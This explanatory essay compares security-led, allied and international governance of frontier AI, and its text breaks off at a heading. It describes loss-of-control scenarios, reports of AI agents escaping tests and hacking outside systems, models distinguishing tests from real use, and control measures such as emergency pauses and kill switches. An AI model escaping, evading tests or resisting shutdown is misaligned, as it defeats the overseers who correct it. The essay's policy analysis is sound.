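# Would Democratic or International Participation Make AI Development Safer than National-Security Control?

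## What is being compared

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems can write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas older kinds of AI did one job, such as ranking search results. A few very large companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them and decide when to release them. Governments increasingly treat them as security assets, because a system that writes good code can also write malicious code, and one that can answer biology questions may help someone plan an attack. Some people therefore want defence and intelligence agencies to lead the work, while others want foreign governments or the public to share in the decisions. Each side says its arrangement would be safer.

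Every such system is built around a model, which is in practice a very large set of numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments initiated at a 2023 summit on AI safety, describes where these numbers come from. A network of simple processing units turns an input into an output, and each weight sets the strength of one connection between units. Developers train the network by running examples through it and adjusting the weights after its mistakes. The chips, data and staff for a leading system cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished weights costs very little. Whoever copies the weights has the model, and a developer who publishes them cannot recall them.

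Loss of control means an AI system pursuing goals its operators did not intend, in ways they cannot readily stop. Many authors use a stricter definition. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which deals with catastrophes, applies it where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) widens the term to include people passively handing over control. The definition affects which incidents count. If an AI agent escaped a test, copied itself to a rented server and ran for two days before engineers found it, the incident would be a loss of control under the looser definition but a near miss under the stricter one.

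The stricter kind is still a forecast. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for it but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds the scenarios weakly plausible and recommends continued monitoring.

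### Who decides now, and who might

The baseline is company-led development, in which private firms decide what to build and release within ordinary law and voluntary commitments. State influence over those firms is growing. In the United States, developers can submit models for a voluntary government review before release, as Buntz (2026) reports in *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*. Six companies have also agreed to hire outside auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually starts with equity stakes, dependence on government contracts, export controls and national-security vetoes rather than a seizure, and he finds versions of this in India, Europe and the Gulf.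 Any alternative should therefore be judged by what it would add to a partly supervised industry, not to one without rules.

In national-security-led development, the defence, intelligence or export-control authorities of one state own, direct or have the final say over frontier AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines the extreme case, in which the US government brings all work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area) into one project under its direct control. The government might not need to buy the companies to do this, because the Defense Production Act lets the president steer industrial supplies towards national defence. If the president steered enough computing power to one project, nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether the law allows this is disputed. In milder versions,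 the firms stay privately owned and an agency has the power to block a release.

A government project can also be civilian. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) contrast the secret, military-led programme that built the atomic bomb with the public, civilian-led Apollo programme that put people on the Moon, and they prefer Apollo as the model for AI. Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. Their version of Apollo would be open to American schools, firms and researchers, but its purpose would still be American leadership, and it would give other countries no say.

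International participation gives other states or international bodies a role in inspecting, approving, owning or building frontier AI. Democratic participation gives the public a role through legislatures, consultations, surveys or citizens' panels. Citizens' panels are groups of ordinary people, chosen by lot or to mirror the population, who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations.

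These arrangements overlap. In a democracy the defence ministry answers to an elected government, so security-led development there already has some public accountability, even if only a little. Hastings-Woodhouse would strengthen it by having Congress give a board of technical experts the legal authority to block the training of a new model. An international project could also have soldiers guarding its building.

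### Degrees of participation

"Having a say" covers at least four things, the weakest of which is being informed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes institutions modeled on those of nuclear arms control, starting with companies notifying their government before a large training run. Notification alone doesn't stop a run, but it lets the government prepare for the result.

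Advising goes a step further. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the panel that reviewed the *International AI Safety Report*. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the report's chair kept final responsibility for the text. The American public has a looser advisory role through a new government task force on AI, headed by the director of national intelligence. The task force is to reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

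Approval is a different kind of power because the participant can say no. Belfield imagines regulators approving training runs in advance, as they do for rocket launches. He also describes chips that start a frontier training run only after every party has signed off on it cryptographically, which gives each party a veto.

The last form of participation is owning or building the technology. Belfield's example is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies in three tiers. A country's tier reflected its financial contribution, how much technology it received and its place in the queue for aircraft. Ownership may bring less control than a veto. For example, Kalash discusses small public stakes without voting rights, whose returns would go into a public fund. US Senator Bernie Sanders proposes much stronger public ownership through a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest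 AI companies, payable in stock. According to *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy*, the government would use its voting shares and board seats to stop decisions that could harm citizens.

People often treat evidence about one of these degrees of participation as if it applied to another. Suppose foreign scientists read a company's test results and spot an error, which the company corrects. That is a reason to show foreign scientists more test results, but not a reason for a foreign veto over releases. A veto might stop a dangerous model, but it might also delay an urgent security fix while two governments disagree about an unrelated issue. Likewise, a deadlock over a veto would not be an argument against inspectors who only look and report.

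Democratic and international participation can also conflict. A treaty body answers to the governments that signed the treaty, and voters in any one country cannot dismiss it. Some of those governments may not answer to voters either. China and Saudi Arabia both nominated members of the safety report's panel, which is easy to accept while the panel comments on drafts. Giving those governments votes on whether a company may release a model would be much harder to defend to an electorate. Belfield avoids this problem by limiting his joint project to the United States and allied democracies, and he bases its legitimacy on their accountability to voters. But this leaves China out until a late stage of agreements with adversaries, although China's fears are the ones such a project would most need to calm.

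A democratic decision in one country can also conflict with international participation. Americans could vote for a public stake in American AI companies. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry whom Buntz quotes, predicts that nobody abroad would then trust those companies, much as Washington distrusts the Chinese equipment maker Huawei.

### Five harms

"Safer" also has several meanings, because an arrangement that protects well against theft may do nothing to stop a dictator. The table separates five harms. Its last column draws on Belfield, who ranked a private project, a national project and a US-led allied project on seven properties. Four of those properties correspond fairly closely to harms in the table.

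| Harm | What happens | Ranked from safest to least safe |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and accidents | The system does damage that its operators did not intend | Allied, national, private |
| Misuse by outsiders | Criminals, terrorists or hostile states use a model they can reach | No separate ranking |
| Theft | Someone copies the model weights | National, allied, private |
| War between states | A rival attacks, or a crisis escalates, out of fear of what the AI makes possible | Allied, private, national |
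| Abuse by those in charge | The people who control the AI use it to dominate others | Allied, private, national |

The ranking is Belfield's own judgement from 2024, and he says the field has no consensus on the matter. He also ranks the allied project last for feasibility. He considers a national project the best protection against theft and the worst against war and abuse, so someone who fears Chinese spies and someone who fears a coup could accept every row and still prefer different projects.

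Official bodies also choose which of these harms to focus on. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that South Korea's AI safety institute has loss of control within its mandate, while the American testing centre focuses mainly on weapons and cyber risks. A government can therefore test a model thoroughly for one harm but barely for another.

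To see how the harms trade off, suppose a company discovers, a month before release, that its new model can break into computer networks unaided. This is a modest assumption. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software.

An intelligence agency with the final say could lock the model away. Misuse by outsiders and theft would become less likely, because criminals would have no access and thieves would face the strongest defences a state can offer. But the agency would know of many flaws in software that hospitals and foreign ministries use every day, and it might prefer to leave them unfixed for use in its own operations rather than tell the software's makers. Rival governments that suspected this would have a reason to hurry their own models or sabotage the agency's, which would make war more likely. Abuse would also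 become more likely, because officials could turn the model on journalists or opposition parties at home.

If the agency told allied governments about the flaws, they could repair their networks and might feel less threatened. But more people would know the secret, and any of those governments could use it against a third country. A public announcement would push software makers to fix the flaws and let legislators ask questions, but criminals would also learn what to look for. The company, left alone, might sell filtered access, which would help both defenders and attackers. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain which side gains more from AI.

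The same pattern appears at the scale of whole programmes. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if the West merged its competing AGI efforts into one. Companies would stop racing each other, but the single project would hold far more power, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing inside it. Its weights would probably be harder to steal but also more tempting to thieves. China might respond by speeding up. The note tentatively concludes that merging would do more harm than good because of power concentration (the gathering of decisive economic, military or political power in very few hands), but its firmest conclusion is that the overall effect is very unclear.

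### What counts as evidence

Everyone in this debate can point to a meeting, a test or a consultation. Whether any of it made AI safer depends on what happened to a safety decision, meaning a choice to test, delay, restrict, change, withdraw or not build an AI system because of the harm it might do. Four questions apply to every case:

1. What was going to happen otherwise?
2. Who intervened?
3. What decision changed?
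4. Did the change reduce harm?

People most easily skip the first question. An agency that demands a three-week delay achieves nothing if the company had already planned one. The last question is usually the hardest. Specialists use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Blocking a model prevents little if anyone can download an equally capable one.

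In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues' account gives fairly clear answers to the first three questions. The models would otherwise have been released with weaker protection, the developers acted on test results, and they changed the terms of release. The effect on harm is difficult to judge, because we don't know how far practical obstacles, such as getting materials, would have stopped the novices anyway. On this account, the credit belongs to company-led development, and crediting the military, foreign inspectors or citizens would require further evidence that they prompted the change.

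A controlled experiment would be far better than a collection of cases, but nobody can run one. It would randomly assign countries to develop frontier AI under security agencies, an international body or close public control, then measure the harm under each. No international body has yet built a frontier system, and the single government project that Hastings-Woodhouse describes is hypothetical. States tend to step in because a model already looks dangerous, so a simple count could find more trouble under closer oversight even if the oversight didn't cause it.

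Rare disasters make the counting harder still. Suppose one arrangement carried a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year and another carried 1 per cent. That difference would matter a great deal, but after five years the riskier arrangement would still have about a 90 per cent chance of a clean record, against 95 per cent for the safer one. An observer would most likely see no catastrophe under either and learn almost nothing about which was safer.

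Researchers rely on indirect evidence, and each kind has a known weakness. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave afterward, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Historical analogies may not fit. Belfield points out that rival states could share CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, because its work had no significant military uses, whereas frontier AI has many. Arguments from incentives depend on assumptions about how officials and rivals would behave, and those may be wrong.

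Governments have to choose without conclusive evidence, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma." Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave citizens unprotected.

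## The case for putting national security agencies in charge

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for security-led development in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *IV. The Project* predicts that the US government will be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner calls this mainly a forecast and says he would almost never favour so large a government role in an industry. But he also calls the project the only sane option, which amounts to recommending it.

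He thinks the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, private firms that build what the government orders. He doesn't expect the army to employ every AI researcher. The leading companies would merge their efforts, more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Civilian products would come later, much as Boeing built bombers for the military and then used the technology in its 707 airliner.

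Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took up the idea. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) makes 32 recommendations, the first of which is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give orders for the supplies they need a "DX rating", so that those orders are filled before other customers'. All 12 commissioners voted for the report as a whole, and two were still promoting the project when Axios (2025) interviewed them the following February.

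In April 2025, Harris and Harris published a more detailed plan, *America's Superintelligence Project*. They had spent a year working out how such a project might succeed or fail, and had interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, special forces operators and AI researchers.

### Why companies might not be enough

The argument starts from military power. Aschenbrenner expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He thinks that a lead of a few months could then decide a war, and that the entire American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. An enemy might have superhuman hacking abilities, or stealthy drone swarms that could destroy America's nuclear weapons before it could launch them. He compares leaving superintelligence to start-ups with letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

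The rest of the case depends heavily on this premise, because an agency needs control over all of frontier AI only if the model is itself the weapon. Armies also need electricity and jet engines, but governments mostly buy these from private firms and keep only the finished weapons secret. If a general model becomes dangerous only when soldiers combine it with secret data and equipment, guarding the data and equipment might be enough.

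Supporters also argue that companies cannot protect such a weapon from foreign spies. Harris and Harris judge that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab. One researcher told them his colleagues joked about being "the leading Chinese AI lab". American agencies do not spy on American companies, so Beijing may know more than Washington about OpenAI's newest work. Faster work by an American lab would benefit only China in one scenario the report describes, in which the lab gets close to superintelligence and China copies what it needs, quietly sabotages the lab and has its own companies finish the job.

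Aschenbrenner proposes extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, who would work in rooms built for classified material and have less freedom to leave. The government would also guard the data centres. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no side on centralisation, cites a RAND study that found companies might be unable to stop a determined state without government help.

Some of the evidence of theft is public. Harris and Harris mention a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and Chinese hackers who obtained a Microsoft key that unlocked customers' encrypted data. But much of their evidence about the labs comes from unnamed insiders, and they blacked out parts of the report, so outsiders cannot check how far the spying goes. A government project would also have security weaknesses from the start. The report acknowledges that American data centres contain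 Chinese parts that could be used for surveillance or sabotage, and that replacing the suppliers would take years.

Aschenbrenner argues for a government chain of command because he thinks the head of a company with superintelligence could overthrow the US government. The executive wouldn't need the staff's cooperation, because AI would already be doing most of their work. The US military could also seize power today, but laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders stand in the way. Aschenbrenner trusts these restraints because they have lasted for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed the first time they were tested. He adds that nobody gives private companies nuclear weapons as a check on the government.

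Harris and Harris also distrust private control, but they are less confident in the existing institutions. They worry that a political appointee on a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. They suggest learning from the nuclear chain of command, which must balance security, speed and democratic accountability. In some situations, base commanders can launch nuclear weapons without waiting for the president, though they face other checks. An AI project would also have to settle which decisions a few people can make immediately and which must go to someone who answers to voters.

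It would also need a way to check the instructions people give the model. The nuclear comparison is less helpful here, because a launch officer decides little more than whether and where to fire, while the user of a general AI system can ask for almost anything.

People well outside the security agencies also object to private control of AI. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. But in a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he complains that the industry is embedding itself within the "Security State". A person can therefore oppose executives controlling superintelligence without wanting intelligence agencies to control it.

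Finally, supporters argue that only a state can compel safety measures that companies would otherwise have to agree on among themselves. Aschenbrenner wants the option of using part of America's lead for safety work, but no company will readily slow down while its competitors continue. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy at the time let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. A single project could set one threshold for pausing and apply it to everyone.

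A state can also tell researchers what its spies have learned about rival projects. At present, the labs and the government don't share even ordinary information well. Dozens of people told Harris and Harris that companies give officials selected facts through their policy teams and don't let technical staff speak to officials directly.

The last of these powers is speed. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to take over AI research, after which the situation could change every week. He thinks ordinary regulation would be far too slow and that managing this period would be more like fighting a war. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a government system built for such emergencies, a network called CRITIC that carries urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

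### Their objections to wider participation

Supporters of security-led development have four main worries about giving other countries or the public a say:

- More people would know the project's secrets, so leaks would be more likely. Harris and Harris want only a small group to have the information behind major decisions.
- Consultation takes time, and a rival could use that time to catch up. Harris and Harris say that even a project's internal checks and balances slow it down.
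- A rival government could sign an agreement and keep building in secret. Aschenbrenner therefore wants rules against the spread of superintelligence that the United States can enforce.
- Hostile members could use their votes to weaken the project, and members who don't understand the technology could block sound decisions.

Even so, Aschenbrenner wants foreign partners. His model for working with close allies is the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it without each other's consent. Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries might join a similar pact to develop AI together. Other countries, including dictatorships, would have no say in its development, but they would receive some of its peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would use superintelligence to attack them. In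 return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on how they used AI.

### Whether command brings safety

An agency in charge of frontier AI could stop a dangerous training run, but it might not want to, because moving fast may serve its security mission.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommends a race to AGI, supported by money, contracts and priority for supplies. The Commission wants the work done at a "pace and scale" that would secure American leadership, but it sets no safety condition. An official who carried out the recommendation faithfully would have a strong reason to hurry without any instruction about when to stop.

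Harris and Harris are more careful. They want the project to be able to halt if it discovers a serious security breach, if controlling superintelligence looks too difficult or if oversight is about to fail. Yet they say that concerns about control must be balanced against "an imperative for speed", and they want the project to help disrupt similar efforts abroad. They accept that the project would use too much electricity to stay hidden, and that China would respond by accelerating its own work and trying to obstruct the American project. They reply that China is already doing much of this.

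Aschenbrenner imagines project leaders whose tests of whether the newest system is under control look ambiguous. A three-month delay would allow a closer look, but intelligence arrives that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He doesn't say what the leaders should do, only that the decision needs a serious chain of command. But a defence agency exists to keep rivals from getting ahead, so it would probably give the intelligence more weight than an unclear test result. A company in the same situation would have commercial reasons to continue. Putting an agency in charge would remove the pressure from domestic competitors, but not the pressure from China.

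The Manhattan Project shows how this pressure can work. Hastings-Woodhouse recounts that several of its scientists later believed mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious. Its leaders accepted a small risk that the first test explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The committee advising the president on nuclear energy consulted four physicists, but they weren't full members and their recommendations weren't binding. A single project carried out during a world war can't show how an AI agency would behave, but it does show that a well-organised chain of command can risk catastrophe because it has misjudged its rival.

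Government control didn't guarantee competence in the early work on the atomic bomb. According to Aschenbrenner, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant, and an American committee spent months ignoring a British report that a bomb was inevitable. He admits he isn't confident that a government AI project would handle the safety problem well, but he thinks companies would do worse.

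A public argument in September 2026 makes that comparison less obvious. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic spying and code-breaking, describes it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind agreed that AI development needed to slow down to allow proper oversight and safety work. The White House played down the risks and argued that slowing down would help China. Executives can call for a slowdown without having to act on it, and the argument was not about a decision on a particular model. But a security agency answers to the president, so under this White House an agency in charge of frontier AI would have been under pressure to go faster than the companies said was safe.

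### Seven features of a more cautious project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks what would make a government project safer if one went ahead. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance (she doesn't give the number) and looked for precedents in government and in dangerous industries. She proposes seven features:

1. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. Staff who disagreed with a decision would have a protected way to challenge it.
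2. The project would define in advance which risks require a halt, and both junior staff and the president could order an emergency pause.
3. A civilian board of technical experts would have legal power to approve or reject major steps.
4. Internal auditors would examine the project's safety practices, while a separate team estimated the probability of catastrophe.
5. A geopolitics division would follow rivals' progress and prepare for crises such as theft of the weights, a threat of war or a coup by people inside the project.
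6. A national laboratory would develop ways to verify international limits on AI, so that the government could switch from racing to negotiating.
7. The project would set limits on how much AI systems may speed up their own development, and plan how to use them for safety research.

Under the pause system, an AI researcher could halt a training run if something looked wrong, just as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord. The researcher might have to justify the decision within an hour, and more senior staff would have to approve a longer pause. The staff member who carried out the halt would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk them out of stopping it.

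The project would also stop at planned checkpoints, for example before the main training run, before staff used the finished model for research and before anyone gave it access to more systems. At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that going ahead is safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. Suitable board members might be hard to find, since most of the 111 AI experts in one survey had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk.

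Two of the proposals directly address the bias towards speed. Under the first, one group would estimate the risks and another would decide whether to accept them. Under the second, the analysts who follow China would work separately from the people building the AI, since builders could use exaggerated reports of Chinese progress to justify going faster.

Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that a project without enough caution and security might damage national security more than leaving things as they are. Without strong safeguards, she expects the organisation's incentives to favour whoever is least worried about the risks. She also thinks researchers may not be able to write a conclusive safety case for very advanced systems by the time they can build them. Following her rules would therefore probably mean long pauses.

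This puts her project at odds with the one the Commission recommended. Congress would be funding a race in which the checkpoints might stop the American side for months or years. Protection against theft might still justify the project, but its leaders would face constant pressure to treat the safety case as a formality. That makes the board's legal power to refuse the most important of the seven features, and also the one that a government trying to move quickly would be most likely to remove.

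### Disagreement within the security camp

Some people with long careers in national security reject the Manhattan Project as a model, including Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, who reported directly to the defence secretary while at the Pentagon. The two want American leadership as much as the Commission does, but they think it is dangerous and wrong to see AGI as a "wonder weapon". They expect it to be useful almost everywhere, so the country that benefits most will be the one whose schools, hospitals, businesses and armed forces learn to use it well. The basic methods have spread around the world since 2017, and trying to restrict them now would mainly slow Americans down.

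They also doubt that the United States would win a race that depends on huge construction projects. China planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was expanding its electricity generation five times as fast as the United States. Secrecy would also reduce public trust. By their count, nuclear power has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, but the public still turned against it because of its association with weapons and invisible radiation.

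Chessen and Martell's Apollo-style programme would not necessarily be cheaper than a Manhattan Project for AI. The original Apollo and Manhattan projects each cost about 0.4 per cent of American GDP a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. The money would pay for safety research, protection of models against theft, new energy supplies and practical uses of AI, such as in health care. The programme would also include diplomacy with China, and Chessen and Martell hope that presenting AGI as a peaceful scientific effort would make conflict less likely.

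They are more convincing about public trust than about China. Apollo's guidance and propulsion technology also had military uses, as they acknowledge, and Chinese planners would look at what American AI could do before they looked at the programme's name. The programme also couldn't be fully open, because it would have to keep some secrets to protect its models from theft.

Critics were still disputing the comparison between AI and the atomic bomb in 2026. Gibbons (2026) argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in the national security magazine War on the Rocks, that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* notes that the US government started the bomb project, oversaw it and understood the science, whereas private companies developed frontier AI. An agency that took over the labs would have authority over the researchers but would still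 depend on them to explain what the systems could do and whether they were safe.

Nguyen would give the security agencies a smaller role. He argues for enforceable standards and independent oversight, writing after a summer in which AI agents escaped from tests and hacked outside systems. Congress would authorise a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body with legal power to set and enforce rules for its members. It would also certify evaluators and respond to incidents. The Commerce Department could be responsible for it, working with the Treasury, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The security agencies could contribute what they know about threats without running the labs.

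Nguyen is just as concerned about who pays the evaluators. AI companies have often paid the people who test their models, and have hired staff away from testing organisations. Nguyen wants the companies to fund an independent non-profit that would then pay the evaluators. The industry would still have some influence because it would supply the money, but a company could no longer punish a critical evaluator by cancelling its contract.

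Nguyen, a former NSA official, also criticises the secrecy of the government's existing tests. The White House runs a voluntary process that checks advanced models for cyber risks, but it has disclosed so little that companies, Congress and allied governments struggle to judge whether the tests are rigorous or fair. Nguyen acknowledges a gap in his own plan, which is that organisations are already using downloadable models, mostly from China, for important decisions. Neither American standards nor an American security agency in charge of every lab in the United States would have much influence over the developers of those models.

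## The case for international scrutiny and joint development

American and Chinese agencies have no authority over laboratories in each other's countries, but an accident in either country could harm people in both. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn of a "unilateralist's curse", in which several developers can each go ahead alone and the least cautious one determines what happens to everyone. They cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

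Supporters of international participation have proposed three remedies. Countries could keep ownership of their AI work but let international inspectors examine it, allies could build frontier AI together, or a worldwide body could be the only organization allowed to do the most dangerous work. The slogan "CERN for AI" does not distinguish between them. Belfield lists versions that would work on AI in general, AI for good causes, and AI safety research, while his own version would train frontier models on the way to AGI.

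### Inspectors

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safeguards and inspects the plants that must follow them. The agency would write common standards, check that companies and governments followed them, and help other countries share in the benefits of AI. Companies would keep their model weights, and national regulators would still decide what they could release.

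Inspection would reduce harm by catching mistakes and reassuring rivals. A government that knows another country is testing its models properly has less reason to skip its own tests. The agency could start with easy checks, such as whether a company has published the safety policy it promised and whether government testers' findings match it. Remote monitoring and visits to data centres would come later. The IAEA's safeguards expanded in the same way, at first covering only research reactors and small power reactors.

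Countries that refused the agency's standards could not import the most advanced chips. This threat works only while frontier AI needs huge numbers of those chips, and Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms let developers manage with fewer. Inspectors would also create a security risk, because some tests may require access to a model's weights.

### An allied partnership

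Belfield also proposes that the US government, allied democracies and the leading AI companies build frontier AI together. The allies would include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some EU countries. He expects the US government to make the final decisions after consulting its partners, who would have no formal decision-making power.

The computing clusters would be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies. Member countries could use the models online, or licensed companies and public agencies could receive copies of the weights, much as nuclear power stations receive uranium from a central enrichment plant. The partnership would have to monitor those copies. It would begin with one pilot model and, if that went well, build a larger cluster every year or two. It would also get priority access to the best chips, so private developers would have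 to join it or work on smaller models.

Belfield rates the partnership safest, and also most legitimate because several elected governments would take part. Corporate projects are the most feasible because they already exist. But investors and limited cash push companies to release products quickly, and companies don't bear all the harm their accidents cause. The people running a national project would also be tempted to rush, to gain an advantage for their country.

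An allied project would have to tell its members when a training run would start and how much computing power it would use. It could then pass some of this information to a rival to show that it wasn't hiding anything larger. A surprise attack would also be harder to organise, since the allies would have to agree to it and keep it secret.

The safety ranking relies on having several decision-makers, but the allies Belfield describes can only object or leave. They have some leverage, because the Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines, Taiwan makes the chips, and Britain and Canada have many of the researchers. But Belfield doubts that East Asian countries would defy the United States while they rely on it for defence against China. If they would not, the partnership would be closer to a national project that keeps its allies informed. He also notes that Britain and Canada gave the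 Manhattan Project research and scientists, but the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

### An Intelsat for AGI

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, proposes a project in which allies would have votes. He models it on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

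Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States shared control of a network it could have built alone. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, so in 1964 it signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. It began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. However, important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of those decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members still disagreed after 60 days. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously, and the network covered the world by 1969.

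MacAskill's project would have nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because they are essential to chip production. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent between them. All countries that followed the rules would share 10 per cent, and new members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and companies would have no vote.

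The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, so it could decide ordinary questions alone, by simple majority. Major decisions, including what values to give the AI, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block any of these decisions alone, but to pass one it would have to persuade five other founders, and any four founders could block it.

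Requiring the founders' agreement could make a large difference. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, another edition of the same note, leaves out this requirement and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. If only founders held voting shares at the start, the United States would have about 78 per cent of the votes and could make even those decisions alone.

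The project would contract a company to build the AI, then encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders so that at least six had to agree to unlock them. MacAskill suggests using Shamir's secret sharing, which can hide a decryption key as a point on a curve and give each founder a different point. With a suitable curve, six founders' points are enough to redraw it and find the key, but five reveal nothing about the key.

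Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have switches to shut down the data centres. The switches and the divided weights would make it harder for the US government to seize the project once it had built AGI. But somebody has to decrypt the weights before the model can run, so dividing them offers less protection once the system is operating in an American data centre. MacAskill concedes that the US government might reject the switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

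Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ calculations, about 50 times what Belfield estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, its leading model in 2023. Non-members that stayed below the limit and did not attack members would receive a share of the profits, cheap but restricted online access to the models, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose access to AI-related trade. MacAskill hopes these benefits would give outsiders less reason to steal the models' weights or race to build their own AGI.

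He wants such a project mainly because one with a monopoly on AGI could slow down at dangerous moments, and he thinks that even a pause of a few months could be extremely valuable. To get further ahead, the project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which he would gladly accept in exchange for more control over its development.

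MacAskill also wants to keep any one country from controlling superintelligence. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice, because nobody else can resist it. That risk is a reason to put several governments in charge, under rules that expire. It is also a reason to fix voting shares, because a country might otherwise gain votes by creating millions of digital citizens.

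The note argues for a coalition of democracies rather than a global body, partly because of a survey. Across all 24 countries surveyed, 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the coalition. But people's views on how their country should be governed are weak evidence of how its diplomats would vote on AI.

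MacAskill supports the plan tentatively and expects many of its details to be wrong. He worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions, power concentration and how unusual the arrangement would be. In a footnote, he says he has become "more hesitant" since first writing the note. He now thinks it more likely that AI's ability to improve its own software will have limited effects, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve the problem of making AI safe.

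Intelsat is least reassuring as a precedent for the promise to renegotiate. In its permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, the United States accepted a 40 per cent cap on its votes, but it was giving up influence only over telephone and television links. The draft AGI treaty calls for a permanent agreement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then, the United States might have overwhelming military superiority, and its partners might have little to bargain with except the switches.

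### A worldwide monopoly

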